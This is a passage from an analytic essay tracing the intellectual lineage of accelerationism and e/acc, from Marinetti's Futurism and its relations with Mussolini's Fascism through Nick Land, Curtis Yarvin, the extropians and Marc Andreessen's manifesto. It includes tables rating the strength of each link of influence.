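A text with P = 10 and A = 5 has an adherence of 5 and a balance of one third. Balance runs from 0, for a text that argues only one side, to 0.5.

The average text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but the executives differed widely. Both of Andreessen's texts were extreme, while Amodei's 2023 speech on his company's safety policy leaned strongly the other way. In ten of the 14 texts, the writer combined the promise of a wonderful future with the claim that technology drives progress. In 13, the writer admitted some risk and then justified it, played it down or offered a technical fix. Andreessen admitted no risk in his manifesto. Five of the seven authors scored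 higher in their later text, and the most extreme scores in both directions came after the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022.

The scoring is biased because refuting a criticism adds to P even if the refutation is correct, and proposing a technical remedy adds to P even if the remedy would work. Pérez-Urbina chose the codes and weights himself and calls the scores rough guides. As he recognises, two texts per person are too few to show a change of mind, because a speech at a safety summit and an essay on AI's benefits would differ even if the same person wrote them in the same week. He also leaves out tweets and podcasts, where e/acc was mainly active.

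Oldenburg and Papyshev compare one text from each of three camps: Andreessen's manifesto, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on harm to marginalised people. They find that all three present the future as fixed unless readers accept the writers' remedy. Three texts can't represent three movements, but the comparison shows that accelerationists' fiercest opponents also appeal to inevitability.

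None of this shows that the words changed anything. Pichai wrote in 2020 that AI needed regulation, and in 2025 that policy shouldn't stifle innovation. In between, ChatGPT appeared and Donald Trump returned to the White House. Pérez-Urbina attributes the executives' language mostly to such events, so in his account politics shaped much of what they wrote. He says he cannot isolate the texts' effect on society and suggests looking for one with experiments and surveys.

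Oldenburg and Papyshev see accelerationist language in Trump's January 2025 order on AI, which frames the technology as a contest for American leadership. They say they don't know whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route, and they recommend interviews to find out. Talk of leadership and barriers is too common to identify a source, since trade associations and presidents of both parties used it long before e/acc. Drafts, records of meetings or a phrase as distinctive as thesis 7 would be far better evidence of influence.

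## How the ideas were passed on from Marinetti to Silicon Valley

Andreessen's use of thesis 7 shows that he knew Marinetti's words in 2023, but not how he came across them. The ideas may have passed from Milan to California through a series of readers, or Andreessen may have gone back a century for a quotation he liked.

Ideas can resemble each other because of documented reading, a shared ancestor, or later adoption, in which a person who already holds a view discovers a predecessor and embraces him. Both influence and adoption produce quotations, so usually only the dates can distinguish them.

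### Four family trees

Land traces the origins of accelerationism without mentioning any Futurist in his 2017 introduction, which the blog Obsolete Capitalism reposted. He says that Marx and Nietzsche grasped important parts of the runaway process, and that accelerationism was already present "in its entirety" in Deleuze and Guattari's 1972 book, four decades before Noys named it. He also counts Marx's 1848 speech on free trade as an accelerationist text.

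Mackay and Avanessian's 2014 anthology, *#ACCELERATE#*, has a longer list, beginning with Marx's "Fragment on Machines" and an extract from Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, in which a writer argues that machines are evolving. The editors take from this extract the idea that humans may prove to be mere pollinators of a machine civilisation, which is close to Land's picture of mankind as a temporary host. The anthology continues with the Russian philosopher Nikolai Fedorov, who wanted science to conquer death and take humanity beyond Earth, and the economist Thorstein Veblen, who expected engineers to overturn the rule of businessmen. It then moves to France around 1970, to Warwick and to the left manifesto. It includes nothing by a Futurist, although its opening section covers the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

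Neither list rules out a passing mention of Marinetti in Land's hundreds of blog posts or the anthology's 536 pages. But people who list a movement's predecessors usually include the ones they know about, unless they find them embarrassing. The anthology's left-wing editors had a good reason to leave out a Fascist. Land has never minded giving offence, so his omission is stronger evidence that he did not consider Marinetti a predecessor.

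Mackay and Avanessian call their genealogy "not the only possible one" and say that the book produces accelerationism itself, as a "fictional or hyperstitional anticipation of intelligence to come". In an interview, CCCB Lab's *The Accelerationist Vertigo (II)*, Mackay says that each new accelerationism tends to keep some of its forerunners' features and reject others. The anthology is therefore good evidence of what accelerationists in 2014 wanted to inherit, but weaker evidence of how each writer came by his ideas.

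Noys puts Futurism first among his historical cases, calling it the "Ur-form of accelerationism", but says he doesn't mean to condemn accelerationism in advance. He relies on similarities between the two, above all the shared dream of fusing bodies with machines, and doesn't trace how the ideas passed from reader to reader between Milan and Warwick. In his 2025 preface, Noys suggests a much closer model for the manifestos of the 2010s, the French philosopher Alain Badiou's *Manifesto for Philosophy*, which appeared in English in 1999.

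In *A Marxist heresy?*, Cunningham writes that the histories of accelerationism traced by the anthology and by Noys meet in France in the 1970s, and that both lead back chiefly to Marx. But accelerationists have drawn on different passages of Marx. The French writers liked the passage in the *Communist Manifesto* where everything solid melts into air, while Williams and Srnicek rely on an 1859 preface where Marx argues that property relations eventually hold back the technology that developed under them.

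Deleuze and Guattari discuss Italian Futurism in an appendix to the second French edition of *Anti-Oedipus*, where they compare several attitudes to the machine from the years around the First World War. They write that the Futurists counted on the machine to develop the nation's productive forces and create a new national man, without questioning the relations of production. They are criticizing Futurism here, not drawing on it. The standard English translation omits the appendix, so few of their British readers would have seen it.

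Andreessen's list is of a different kind. The *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* page on Kris Yotam's wiki counts 56 "patron saints" at the end of the manifesto, including Nietzsche, Marinetti, Land, and the Twitter accounts of Beff Jezos and bayeslord. The list is less far-right than the title of Vice's *Major Tech Investor Calls Architect of Fascism a Saint in Unhinged Manifesto* might suggest. About a third of the saints are economists, from Adam Smith to William Nordhaus, and others include libertarian writers such as Isabel Paterson and Rose Wilder Lane, and Kevin Kelly and Louis Rossetto of *Wired*. Andreessen included Land but not Marx, Deleuze or Guattari, whose work Land drew on, which suggests that Andreessen did not come to his ideas by the route that Land and the anthology describe.

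### Nietzsche as the common source

Land and Andreessen both include Nietzsche in their lists, while Marinetti wrote a chapter denying that he owed Nietzsche anything. In 2025 Noys admitted that his book had underestimated Nietzsche's influence. He now thinks accelerationists took from Nietzsche their aggressive tone, scorn for bourgeois culture and fondness for myth.

Nietzsche's influence on accelerationism is well documented. Deleuze and Guattari credit him with the phrase that gave accelerationism its name. Land's first book was a study of Georges Bataille, a French writer heavily influenced by Nietzsche, and Mark Fisher called Land "our Nietzsche". Noys first came across Land's work in the early 1990s while writing a thesis on Bataille. On the day Andreessen published his manifesto, Fortune (2023) noted that he wants people to think less about the myth of Prometheus and more about Nietzsche's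 superman. Andreessen also quotes a long passage on the "last man", Nietzsche's name for someone who wants only comfort.

Marinetti and Land both drew on Nietzsche, which partly explains why both had contempt for pity and saw humanity as something to get beyond. They took these ideas in opposite directions, with Marinetti wanting harder, stronger men who would command the machines. According to MacDougald's *The Darkness Before the Right*, Land thought the death of God ended in a desire to be destroyed, with capitalism as the agent of destruction.

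Marinetti and Land both admired Nietzsche, but his influence can't explain their enthusiasm for machines, because he didn't share it. He complained that machine work made people active and uniform and left them desperately bored. Marinetti got his enthusiasm from cars and aeroplanes, and Land got his from cybernetics and science fiction. On present evidence, they came to it separately, eighty years apart, each through the technology of his own day.

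### From Warwick to Shanghai

Land taught at Warwick from 1987 to 1998. MacDougald says Land resigned to do more radical work with a group of loyal graduate students, while the New Yorker article that Kritik Bakış reposted as *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026) describes a breakdown after heavy stimulant use and the loss of his job. In the early 2000s he worked in Shanghai as a journalist and editor of travel guides, and wrote in praise of the American war on terror.

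Compact, an American magazine that interviewed Land in 2025, traces his turn to disappointed hopes for radical technological change. In 1995 he told the *Guardian* that a "really big upheaval" was coming in 1996, when computers, broadcasting and telecommunications would merge. His circle then placed similar hopes in the date change of 2000. Instead the dotcom bubble burst and Facebook arrived. The Warwick group had looked forward to anonymous swarms online, but Facebook's users posted under their real names. Land also saw the companies that ran the new internet as strongly progressive. He had always blamed a "human security system" for holding capitalism back, and from then on he identified it mostly with the progressive left.

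By this account, Land changed his view of who was obstructing acceleration but kept the rest of his theory, and neoreaction gave him a political programme for it. This fits his earlier writing, since he called for freeing the market from socialist regulation as early as 1993.

### What Land took from Yarvin

Curtis Yarvin, a programmer, began a blog under the name Mencius Moldbug in 2007. Land's essay "The Dark Enlightenment" (2012) is largely a commentary on it. Land adopted Yarvin's term "the Cathedral" for the universities and news media that, Yarvin believes, decide what respectable people may think. He also adopted Yarvin's claim that progressive politics is a religion in disguise, descended from the radical Protestant sects of seventeenth-century England, and his proposed remedy of running the state as a company under a chief executive.

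The essay also draws on political economy. Land argues that parties compete by buying votes, so the state grows under every government and nobody plans beyond the next election. MacDougald traces this argument to respectable political economists such as Mancur Olson and James Buchanan, who analysed how interest groups capture democratic governments. Neoreactionaries took the distinction between "voice" (taking part in decisions) and "exit" (leaving) from the economist Albert Hirschman. Land wants subjects to have no voice and complete freedom to leave, so that governments have to compete for residents as shops compete for customers.

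The proposal has an obvious gap, since a shop can't stop a customer from leaving with his money, but a ruler who answers to nobody can close the border or seize a house. MacDougald also doubts the diagnosis. Government spending in the United States has risen over a century, but top tax rates and union membership have fallen since the mid-twentieth century, so politics doesn't always move to the left. Land's examples of good authoritarian government are Singapore, Hong Kong and Shanghai, but he could as easily have picked poor dictatorships. He also spends a long stretch of the essay on race, where MacDougald finds him evasive about the movement's racism.

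Land then adapted the borrowed idea to his own theory. In a 2013 post he tells readers to imagine whatever would be needed to stop capitalism's runaway acceleration, "and the Cathedral is what it will be". Yarvin's Cathedral consists of professors and journalists, but Land's can include anything that restrains capitalism, so no evidence could show that it doesn't exist. Hui (2017), in *On the Unhappy Consciousness of Neoreactionaries*, thinks Land gradually moves away from Yarvin as the essay goes on.

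In 2012, the ideas were moving from California to Land in Shanghai. Yarvin worked in Silicon Valley, and the investor Peter Thiel backed his company. Land quotes Thiel's 2009 remark that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible.

### Two ways of despising parliament

Marinetti and Land both treat elected government as an obstacle, but for nearly opposite reasons. Marinetti thought parliaments were feeble and worn out, places where lawyers made speeches while the nation's energy went to waste. He liked mass excitement, and in thesis 11 of the founding manifesto he promises to sing of great crowds stirred by work, pleasure and riot. Land's neoreactionaries see the politically awakened public as "a howling irrational mob", and Land objects to democracy because it gives this mob what it asks for.

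They also differ about what should follow. Marinetti wanted war and national greatness, while Land wanted less politics of any sort. In another 2013 post, Land writes that markets, machines and monsters might inspire his side, but adds, "Rulers of any kind? Not so much." MacDougald distinguishes Land's programme from fascism because it involves no mass mobilisation and no cult of violence. It is still a programme for dictatorship, and its chief executive is hard to reconcile with Land's remark about rulers.

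Land and Yarvin differ from Marinetti even in their attitudes to the past. Marinetti wanted to destroy museums, whereas Land appeals to the ancient view that democracy is a decadent stage on the way to tyranny, and Yarvin calls himself a Jacobite, after the supporters of Britain's exiled Stuart kings. Land's acknowledged sources are enough to explain his attack on democracy, and nothing in its content points to Futurism as a source.

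### Land's return

In October 2025 the broadcaster Tucker Carlson spent nearly half an hour of his show on Land. His guest, Conrad Flynn, said that Land's ideas were "huge in Silicon Valley" and that people in the industry were using AI to summon demons. Carlson held up the "numogram", a diagram the Warwick group had used in its occult fiction, and Flynn said that Land used it to talk to spirits called lemurs. The group had taken the lemurs from a short story by the novelist William Burroughs.

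In the interview *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*, Sobchak asked Land whether the lemurs were allegorical. Land answered that they were not metaphors, and that Carlson's phrase "time-traveling AIs from the future" was roughly the idea. He said that by possession he meant that people don't originate all their own thoughts.

Other coverage soon followed, some of it from the industry. On 12 October Andreessen's firm published a podcast episode, *Monitoring the Situation #3* (Dell, Boyle and colleagues, 2025), whose blurb calls Land "Silicon Valley's favorite Dark Enlightenment philosopher". Passage Press, a far-right publisher, brought out a collection of Land's blog posts. Spike's *Nick Land November* suggests that people were interested partly because Vice-President JD Vance had read neoreactionary blogs, and partly because a theory of runaway machines no longer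 sounded mad.

In early 2026 Land came to San Francisco for his first public appearance in the United States since 2016. Richard Craib, whose hedge fund lets AI choose its trades, paid for the flight, and David Holz, the founder of the image generator Midjourney, hosted about a hundred people in a mansion. Land and Yarvin met for the first time and, according to the New Yorker's reporter, had little to say to each other. Yarvin said that nobody knew where things were going, and Land agreed. A podcaster in the audience took the evening as proof that the Dark Enlightenment was over, because most of what its followers wanted had happened. Afterwards employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Midjourney sat round a fire pit and asked Land about the fate of humanity. The reporter didn't find their questions especially right-wing.

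Land had told Compact that he was surprised too. Neoreactionaries had dismissed voting, and then a coalition much like theirs came close to power through an election. He said he was rethinking his ideas and couldn't claim "some kind of prophetic vindication".

When Compact asked Nick Land how much he had influenced the industry, he said he had "no idea" and no regular contact with anyone in it. He also rejected the view that he had a drug-fuelled idea that spread to Silicon Valley, saying "the picture is completely the other way". He means that AI is reaching back from the future, as he has argued since 1993, and that it produced both his writings and the companies.

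The ordinary version of the claim, that the industry didn't get its direction from Land, is much easier to defend. Land turned out to be right when he praised neural networks in "Meltdown" over AI that follows hand-written rules, but researchers had already been building them for decades, and the method that made them trainable on a large scale became well known in 1986. OpenAI's founders said in 2015 that they wanted to make AI safe and widely shared, a very different aim from Land's.

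The evidence for his popularity also comes from a small circle. Andreessen called him his "favorite philosopher", Andreessen's firm said the same for all of Silicon Valley, and a few rich admirers arranged the party. People in the industry did tell the New Yorker that more reading groups were taking up his books, which shows interest among people who were already building AI.

### What e/acc took from Land

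In a footnote to *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon and bayeslord credit Land with seeing capitalism as intelligence, and refer to his "original founding text for accelerationism" without naming it. The wording in the body of the notes is better evidence of a link to Land. Verdon and bayeslord write that the process they favour tends towards a limit known as the "technocapital singularity", and in the first sentence of Land's "Meltdown" a technocapital singularity captures the Earth. The e/acc founders are unlikely to have coined that phrase independently, although they could have picked it up from somebody who had read Land.

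They differ from Land in most other respects. Land described a feedback loop with no purpose beyond itself, while they appeal to thermodynamics and have a goal, the spread of consciousness to the stars. Land was writing against democracy in 2013, but their objections in 2022 are to regulators and planners, and they give "CCP-style" surveillance by the Chinese state as an example of control that will fail. Land said nothing against the Chinese system to Sobchak's readers, and he has described its mixture of communism and capitalism as the greatest engine of development the world has known.

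One footnote in the notes comes closer to neoreaction, describing an "archipelago" of small states that compete for members and capital. The idea resembles the competing governments in Yarvin's and Land's writing, but the notes credit it to Balaji Srinivasan, a technology investor who promotes states founded online.

### Libertarians before accelerationists

California had its own version of these ideas before anyone there is known to have read Land. In 1988 the philosopher Max More and the lawyer Tom Morrow, both writing under names they had chosen, started the magazine *Extropy*. The extropians believed in boundless expansion, "dynamic optimism", the remaking of human beings by technology, and spontaneous order, which was Hayek's term for patterns such as markets that arise without a planner. In other words they combined free markets, space and minds in new bodies thirty years before e/acc.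 (They did want to defeat entropy, whereas Verdon wants to help produce it.)

The extropians plausibly influenced e/acc, but the influence is poorly documented. Verdon and bayeslord contrast themselves with transhumanism, the movement for improving human beings that the extropians helped to shape, so they knew the movement they were departing from. The extropians also influenced e/acc's opponents. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did most to spread the fear of superintelligence, both took part in the extropians' email discussions in the 1990s. That helps to explain why the two sides agree that superintelligence is coming and disagree mainly about whether to hurry.

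The dates are clearer in Andreessen's case. He argued in "Why Software Is Eating the World" (2011) that software companies would take over most industries, and in "It's Time to Build" (2020) that America had lost the will to make things. Neither essay mentions Land or Marinetti. The day after "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" appeared, Fortune (2023) rightly described it as above all a defence of infinite growth and libertarian capitalism. Without Marinetti and Land, the manifesto would lose three sentences and some of its bravado, and the "techno-capital machine" would need another name, but the argument about growth, prices and wages would remain.

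Even the one substantial idea e/acc took from Land has a libertarian counterpart in Hayek's account of prices. Land added that the system has its own goals and will discard humans, which is the part Andreessen rejects.

Silicon Valley's influence on Land is easier to prove. In a 1994 BBC documentary, *Visions of Heaven and Hell*, Land said that computers and companies were moving from central command to flat networks, and Silicon Valley writers said much the same in the film. Around that time he also reviewed Kelly's book *Out of Control*, which he read as a case against control from the top. He learned from Californian writers then, and again from Yarvin and Thiel in 2012. Some of the ideas Andreessen admires in Land therefore came from Silicon Valley, though Land expressed them in a darker style.

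| Link | Kind of link | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nietzsche to Marinetti | Documented reading | Marinetti's chapter denying the debt, and shared themes | Strong |
| Marinetti to Deleuze and Guattari | Documented reading | Critical remarks in an appendix | Strong for knowledge, none for borrowing |
| Marx and Nietzsche to Deleuze and Guattari | Documented reading | Quotation and acknowledged debt | Strong |
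| Deleuze and Guattari to Land | Documented reading | He quotes them at length and uses their vocabulary | Strong |
| Marinetti to Land | Shared ancestor, Nietzsche | Land's list of forerunners omits the Futurists | Weak for direct influence |
| Kelly to Land | Documented reading | Land's review of *Out of Control* | Strong for reading, moderate for influence |
| Yarvin to Land | Documented reading | "The Dark Enlightenment" is a commentary on his blog | Strong |
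| Land to Williams and Srnicek | Documented reading | They name him and argue against him | Strong |
| Land to e/acc | Documented reading | A footnote, and the phrase "technocapital singularity" | Strong for one idea and some vocabulary |
| Extropians to e/acc | Possible ancestor | The same combination of beliefs, and a reference to transhumanism | Moderate |
| Free-market economists to Andreessen | Documented reading | About a third of his saints, and most of his arguments | Strong |
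| Marinetti to Andreessen | Later adoption | Thesis 7 and the list of saints | Strong for reading, weak for influence |
| Land to Andreessen | Later adoption | "Techno-capital machine" and the list of saints | Strong for reading, weak for influence |
| Land to AI companies in general | Later adoption | Reading groups and one well-attended evening | Weak |

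## The Italian Futurists and the Fascist state

Marinetti was one of the few people in this history who had a head of government, Benito Mussolini, as an ally. The two campaigned together for war in 1915 and founded Fascism in 1919. Marinetti left the movement in 1920, later returned, and died in 1944 in the small republic that Mussolini ran in northern Italy under German protection. Each man wanted something from the other, and the terms of their alliance changed as Mussolini grew stronger.

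### The campaign for war

Italy was an ally of Germany and Austria-Hungary when war broke out in 1914, but it stayed neutral. The Futurists wanted it to fight Austria, which ruled Italian-speaking Trento and Trieste. *Futurism and the Birth of Fascism* (Donátková, 2020) describes their campaign. On 15 September, after the first act of a Puccini opera in Milan, Marinetti unrolled an Italian flag from the upper gallery while the painter Carlo Carrà tore up the Austrian colours on the opposite side. The next day they burned an Austrian flag in the city's main arcade, and police locked up Marinetti and several friends for a few days. Another painter, Giacomo Balla, designed "anti-neutral" suits in the Italian national colours. The Futurists also declared the watermelon the national fruit, because a ripe one has much more red than green or white.

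Mussolini was then the editor of the Socialist newspaper *Avanti!* and opposed the war until October. He lost his job after changing his mind, and in November he started his own paper, *Il Popolo d'Italia*, with money from industrialists, including Giovanni Agnelli, the founder of Fiat. The Socialists expelled him. Marinetti told an interviewer in February 1915 that Mussolini's rebellion was a clear sign of "Futurist awareness". On 12 April police arrested both men at a demonstration in Rome. They released Mussolini the same evening and held Marinetti for several days.

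The campaign had less effect on events than either man liked to think. The government secretly signed a treaty with Britain, France and Russia on 26 April, in return for territory, before the largest demonstrations took place in May. Donátková calls those demonstrations essentially unnecessary. The prime minister, Antonio Salandra, had quietly encouraged some of the campaigners so that his government would seem to be giving way to the public. Even the Futurists' friends in Florence complained that the Milan group's protests were "modest and unimportant". The historian Selena Daly, who has studied the movement's war years, finds no real political significance in what the Futurists did while Italy was neutral.

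In *Democrazia futurista*, Marinetti (1919) claims that his 1909 manifesto already contained the whole First World War and that only the Futurists had foreseen it. He lists twelve Futurists who died at the front, including the architect Antonio Sant'Elia. Mussolini, who also served, didn't share Marinetti's delight in mechanised war. He wrote during the war that modern civilisation had turned people into machines and that the war had made this unbearable.

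### The Futurist Political Party

Marinetti announced his party while the war was still going on, in the Florence newspaper L'Italia Futurista (1918) on 11 February. He kept it separate from the art movement and welcomed members who disliked Futurist art, since he thought ordinary people would always lag behind artists. His manifesto is unusually detailed. He demanded:

- **Government:** votes for all men and women, proportional representation, deputies as young as 22, and the end of the Senate. Parliament would have more industrialists, farmers, engineers and merchants, and as few lawyers and professors as possible. If it still worked badly, voters would replace it with 20 technicians, and an assembly of 20 people under thirty would spur them on.
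- **Church and family:** the expulsion of the papacy, an Italy without churches, priests or bells, easy divorce, and a gradual move from marriage to free love, with children in the care of the state.
- **Work:** the right to strike, an eight-hour day, minimum wages, equal pay for women and workers' pensions.
- **Property:** progressive taxes, heavy taxes on inheritance, the seizure of half of all profits from war supplies, land for veterans, and public ownership of badly farmed land and of all waters and mines.
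- **The state:** free justice, elected judges, no political police, and two thirds fewer civil servants, with double pay for the heads of department.
- **Schools:** compulsory secular schooling and gymnastics, no classical education, fewer universities, and "schools of courage".
- **The army:** complete victory over Austria, and then a very small army with a great many officers. His example has 60,000 officers for 200,000 men.
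- **Modernisation:** new roads and railways, merchant ships, canals, the drainage of malarial land, industry in the cities that lived off their past, and less reliance on tourists.

Most of the economic demands would have suited a moderate socialist. The technological demands are surprisingly modest for a man who had imagined electricity making forests grow. He mentions neither aircraft nor electricity, though he does demand public ownership of waters, which could have driven dynamos.

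The details of the party's programme kept changing. A later printing in Marinetti's collected manifestos raises the share of war profits to be seized from half to two thirds. In *Democrazia futurista* he dropped parliament altogether in favour of 30 or 40 young directors, whom the people would elect through trade associations, and proposed a small volunteer army in place of conscription. He boasted that no other party in history had been conceived by a group of artists.

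### Who wrote the Fascist programme?

Mussolini founded the Fasci di Combattimento, the first Fascist organisation, at a meeting on Piazza San Sepolcro in Milan on 23 March 1919. Marinetti took part and joined the central committee. Reference works often name him as joint author of the Fascist programme with Alceste De Ambris, a syndicalist (someone who wanted trade unions to run the economy).

The meeting did not adopt that programme. According to Rumi (1963), in *Mussolini e il «programma» di San Sepolcro*, it passed three short declarations. In the first, the Fascists saluted the war dead and promised to support veterans' demands; in the second, they claimed Fiume and Dalmatia, across the Adriatic; and in the third, they promised to sabotage the candidates of anyone who had opposed the war. Mussolini's newspaper did not print the programme until 6 June, and several historians misdated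 it to March. Rumi quotes one of them, Angelo Tasca, who thought that the central committee issued it with an election in view and that it was much further left than Mussolini wanted. In Tasca's view, Mussolini accepted his friends' phrases and then interpreted away their meaning.

Marinetti sat on the committee and may well have had a say in the programme, but the text shows little sign of his influence. Like the Futurists, the Fascists wanted votes for women, an end to the Senate, an eight-hour day, minimum wages and the seizure of war profits, in their case 85 per cent of them (English translation in ARPLAN's *Programme and Postulates of the Fasci di Combattimento*, 2019). But people on the left had demanded most of these things for years, and the programme omits the odder Futurist demands, such as expelling the Pope, easy divorce and an assembly of people under thirty. Like Marinetti,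 the Fascists wanted councils of experts, but each trade or profession would elect its own, which is a syndicalist idea. De Ambris therefore has a better claim to authorship than Marinetti.

Günter Berghaus thinks Fascism drew heavily on the Futurist party's programme. Emilio Gentile counts the Futurists among the creators of Fascist political culture, particularly of its myth of a national revolution led by new men. Both describe influence, which doesn't depend on joint authorship. Ialongo (2015), in *Filippo Tommaso Marinetti*, concentrates on Marinetti as the person who chiefly determined Futurist politics, and classes him as a *diciannovista*, a man of 1919, when Fascism was at its most radical.

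Rumi doubts that it was ever very radical. In August 1918 Mussolini had taken the words "socialist daily" off his newspaper's masthead and dedicated it to "fighters and producers". By producers he meant mainly bold industrialists, some of whom were paying him. Ansaldo, a maker of steel, ships and guns, placed 24 advertisements in the paper between July and the armistice in November, and none in the following eight weeks. Rumi treats this as a minor sign that industry was moving away from Mussolini just as he had to find a new following. He found it among the veterans. The Futurists were useful to him there because they had friends in the *arditi*, the army's assault troops, and long experience of causing public disturbances. On 15 April 1919 Marinetti and a group of *arditi* joined in a raid that wrecked the offices of *Avanti!*.

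### Defeat, break and return

In November 1919 Marinetti stood for parliament in Milan on Mussolini's list. The list won fewer than 5,000 votes out of about 270,000 and no seats. Two days later police searched for weapons and arrested both men. Mussolini was free again within a day or so, but Marinetti spent about three weeks in prison. Daly writes in The Conversation's *How the Italian Futurists shaped the aesthetics of modernity* that the election result persuaded Marinetti that parliamentary politics wasn't for him, and that he disbanded his party.

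After the defeat, Mussolini concluded that he had no future competing with the Socialists for workers, and he looked for allies among landowners, employers and Catholics. At the Fascist congress of May 1920, Marinetti wanted to fight the monarchy and expel the Pope, but Mussolini refused. Marinetti and other Futurists resigned a few days later, complaining that the movement had turned reactionary. Marinetti had noted privately in 1918 that Mussolini was a megalomaniac who would end up as a reactionary. He spent the next two years without a party. In the pamphlet *Beyond Communism* (1920), he proposed to put artists in power and cure the misery of the poor with free concerts and exhibitions.

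The Fascists grew without Marinetti. Their squads, often funded by landowners, broke up unions and Socialist town councils, and in October 1922 the king made Mussolini prime minister. Marinetti now had more to gain from a reconciliation than Mussolini did. In 1923 Marinetti addressed a manifesto to the new government, asking for protection for young artists and a bank that would lend against their work. Mussolini endorsed the ideas, but no such bank was created.

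Marinetti's support mattered most in 1924, when Mussolini nearly lost power after Fascists murdered the Socialist deputy Giacomo Matteotti. That year Marinetti published *Futurism and Fascism*, dedicated to his "dear and great friend" Mussolini, and in November a Futurist congress urged Mussolini to get rid of parliament and recover the spirit of 1919. Mussolini abolished the opposition over the next two years for his own reasons, but he did not revive that spirit.

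On 11 February 1929, eleven years to the day after a Futurist manifesto had called for the expulsion of the papacy, Mussolini signed a treaty with the Pope that recognised Vatican City as a state and Catholicism as the state religion. Five weeks later the government appointed Marinetti to its new Royal Academy of Italy. He accepted the seat, which came with a salary and the title of Excellency, although in 1909 he had wanted to destroy "academies of every kind". By then he had given up every political demand that Mussolini disliked in exchange for a secure position for himself and some protection for his movement.

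### What the regime built, and who decided

Scholars disagree about how much the Futurists mattered politically. *Art, nationalism and war* credits them with a "powerful impact on Italian politics", while *Per un'interpretazione dei rapporti fra futurismo e fascismo* (2024) follows the historian Roger Griffin in clearing them of much of the responsibility for what the regime did. The second view is easier to defend, at least on technology policy.

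| Field | Earlier Futurist demand | What happened under Fascism | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | None in the 1918 programme | A separate air force in 1923, then mass flights across the Atlantic | Mussolini, the air minister Italo Balbo |
| Electricity | Public ownership of all waters | Output roughly tripled, mostly from private dams | Private power companies, with state concessions |
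| Malarial land | Drainage | Workers drained the Pontine Marshes near Rome | The agricultural economist Arrigo Serpieri and a veterans' agency |
| Failing industry | None | The state took over the big banks' industrial shares in 1933 | The financier Alberto Beneduce, the finance ministry |
| Self-sufficiency | Less foreign wheat, from 1930 | A wheat campaign from 1925, controls on imports from the mid-1930s | Mussolini, the currency minister Felice Guarneri |

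Aviation is the most promising case for Futurist influence, because Marinetti had praised flight since 1909 and Mussolini, who took flying lessons, made it a symbol of his rule. But Britain had created an independent air force in 1918 without Futurist influence, and the Italian general Giulio Douhet had argued for air power since before the war. Balbo, who ran the air force from 1926 to 1933, had risen as a leader of Fascist squads. In 1933 he led 24 flying boats to Chicago, with great publicity. The next year the Italian pilot Francesco Agello reached 709 kilometres an hour in a racing seaplane. Funding records for their own sake comes close to Marinetti's idea of speed, though Britain and the United States had competed for the same trophies. The records did not give Italy a modern air force, and one of its main fighters when it entered the Second World War was a biplane, the Fiat CR.42.

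Italy's electrification went against the Futurists' demands. A 1916 decree, issued six years before the Fascists took power, put most water under public control and let private companies build dams on long concessions. Mussolini kept this arrangement. The largest company, Edison of Milan, had been building power stations since the 1880s, and the engineer Giacinto Motta ran it for most of the Fascist period. Italy nationalised its electricity only in 1962, under a democratic government.

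The Fascist drainage of the Pontine Marshes matched a Futurist demand, but Italian governments had been passing laws to drain marshes since the 1880s, and popes had tried to drain the Pontine Marshes long before that. The agency that drained them was set up for veterans in December 1917, two months before Marinetti demanded land for soldiers.

Alberto Beneduce, a statistician and former reformist socialist, helped to create that agency. In 1933 he also designed the state's answer to the Depression, which was unlike anything a Futurist had proposed. Italy's three largest banks owned so many shares in failing companies that they were close to collapse, so a new public body, the Institute for Industrial Reconstruction (IRI), took over the shares. IRI ended up with most of the shipbuilding industry and almost half of steel production. Beneduce was trying to save the banks and thought the arrangement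 would be temporary, but IRI lasted until the end of the century.

### Aerial paintings, rice and milk

The Futurists' contributions to these policies were small and mostly came afterwards. In September 1929 Marinetti and eight other artists announced aerial painting, which would depict the world as a pilot sees it, tilting and rushing past. The air force was already six years old, and its flights gave the painters their subject.

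In December 1930 Marinetti attacked pasta in a Turin newspaper. He claimed that it made Italians slow, pessimistic and neutral, and that giving it up would free the country from expensive foreign wheat and help its rice growers. This was the closest he came to a policy proposal in those years, and its economic argument was quite sensible. But Mussolini had been trying to increase wheat production since 1925, when he launched his "battle for grain" with tariffs and prizes for farmers. The government never tried to abolish pasta. It set up a national rice board in 1931, but it did so because prices had collapsed and growers were in trouble.

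Marinetti's work for the textile company SNIA Viscosa is the clearest case of Futurism promoting Fascist industry without directing it. After Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the League of Nations imposed sanctions, and the regime wanted replacements for imported raw materials. SNIA produced Lanital, an imitation wool made from milk casein by a process invented by the chemist Antonio Ferretti. In 1937 its propaganda office published Marinetti's *The Poem of the Milk Dress*, with a layout by the designer Bruno Munari. Marinetti then wrote a poem about Torviscosa, the town SNIA built around a plantation of cane for making artificial fibre. He was sincere enough, since a dress made of milk is a very Futurist object. But the process, the factory and the market existed before the poem, and the company hired him to advertise them. Lanital tore easily when wet and largely disappeared after the war.

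The Futurists did have some influence on how public buildings looked. Angiolo Mazzoni, who designed railway stations and post offices for the ministry of communications, joined the movement in 1933. He commissioned five large paintings on communication by land, sea, air, telegraph and radio for the Palermo post office from Benedetta Cappa, a Futurist painter and Marinetti's wife. He was spending public money on Futurist ideas, but he was choosing the decoration for a post office the ministry would have built anyway.

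### Rome and the attack on modern art

In 1918 L'Italia Futurista carried a pledge on its masthead to erase the glory of Rome with a greater Italian glory. The Fascist regime instead glorified ancient Rome. In the early 1930s Mussolini demolished a crowded quarter of central Rome to build a broad avenue between the Colosseum and his office, with ancient ruins on both sides. He wanted a modern parade road from which marchers would see the emperors' forums. In 1937 he opened a huge exhibition for the two-thousandth anniversary of Augustus's birth.

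Mussolini also declined to make any style official, which suited him because artists of every school competed for his favour. Futurists received rooms at the Venice Biennale and some commissions, but so did painters who admired the Renaissance. Ialongo's chapter on Marinetti in the 1930s is titled "Isolation and Impotence".

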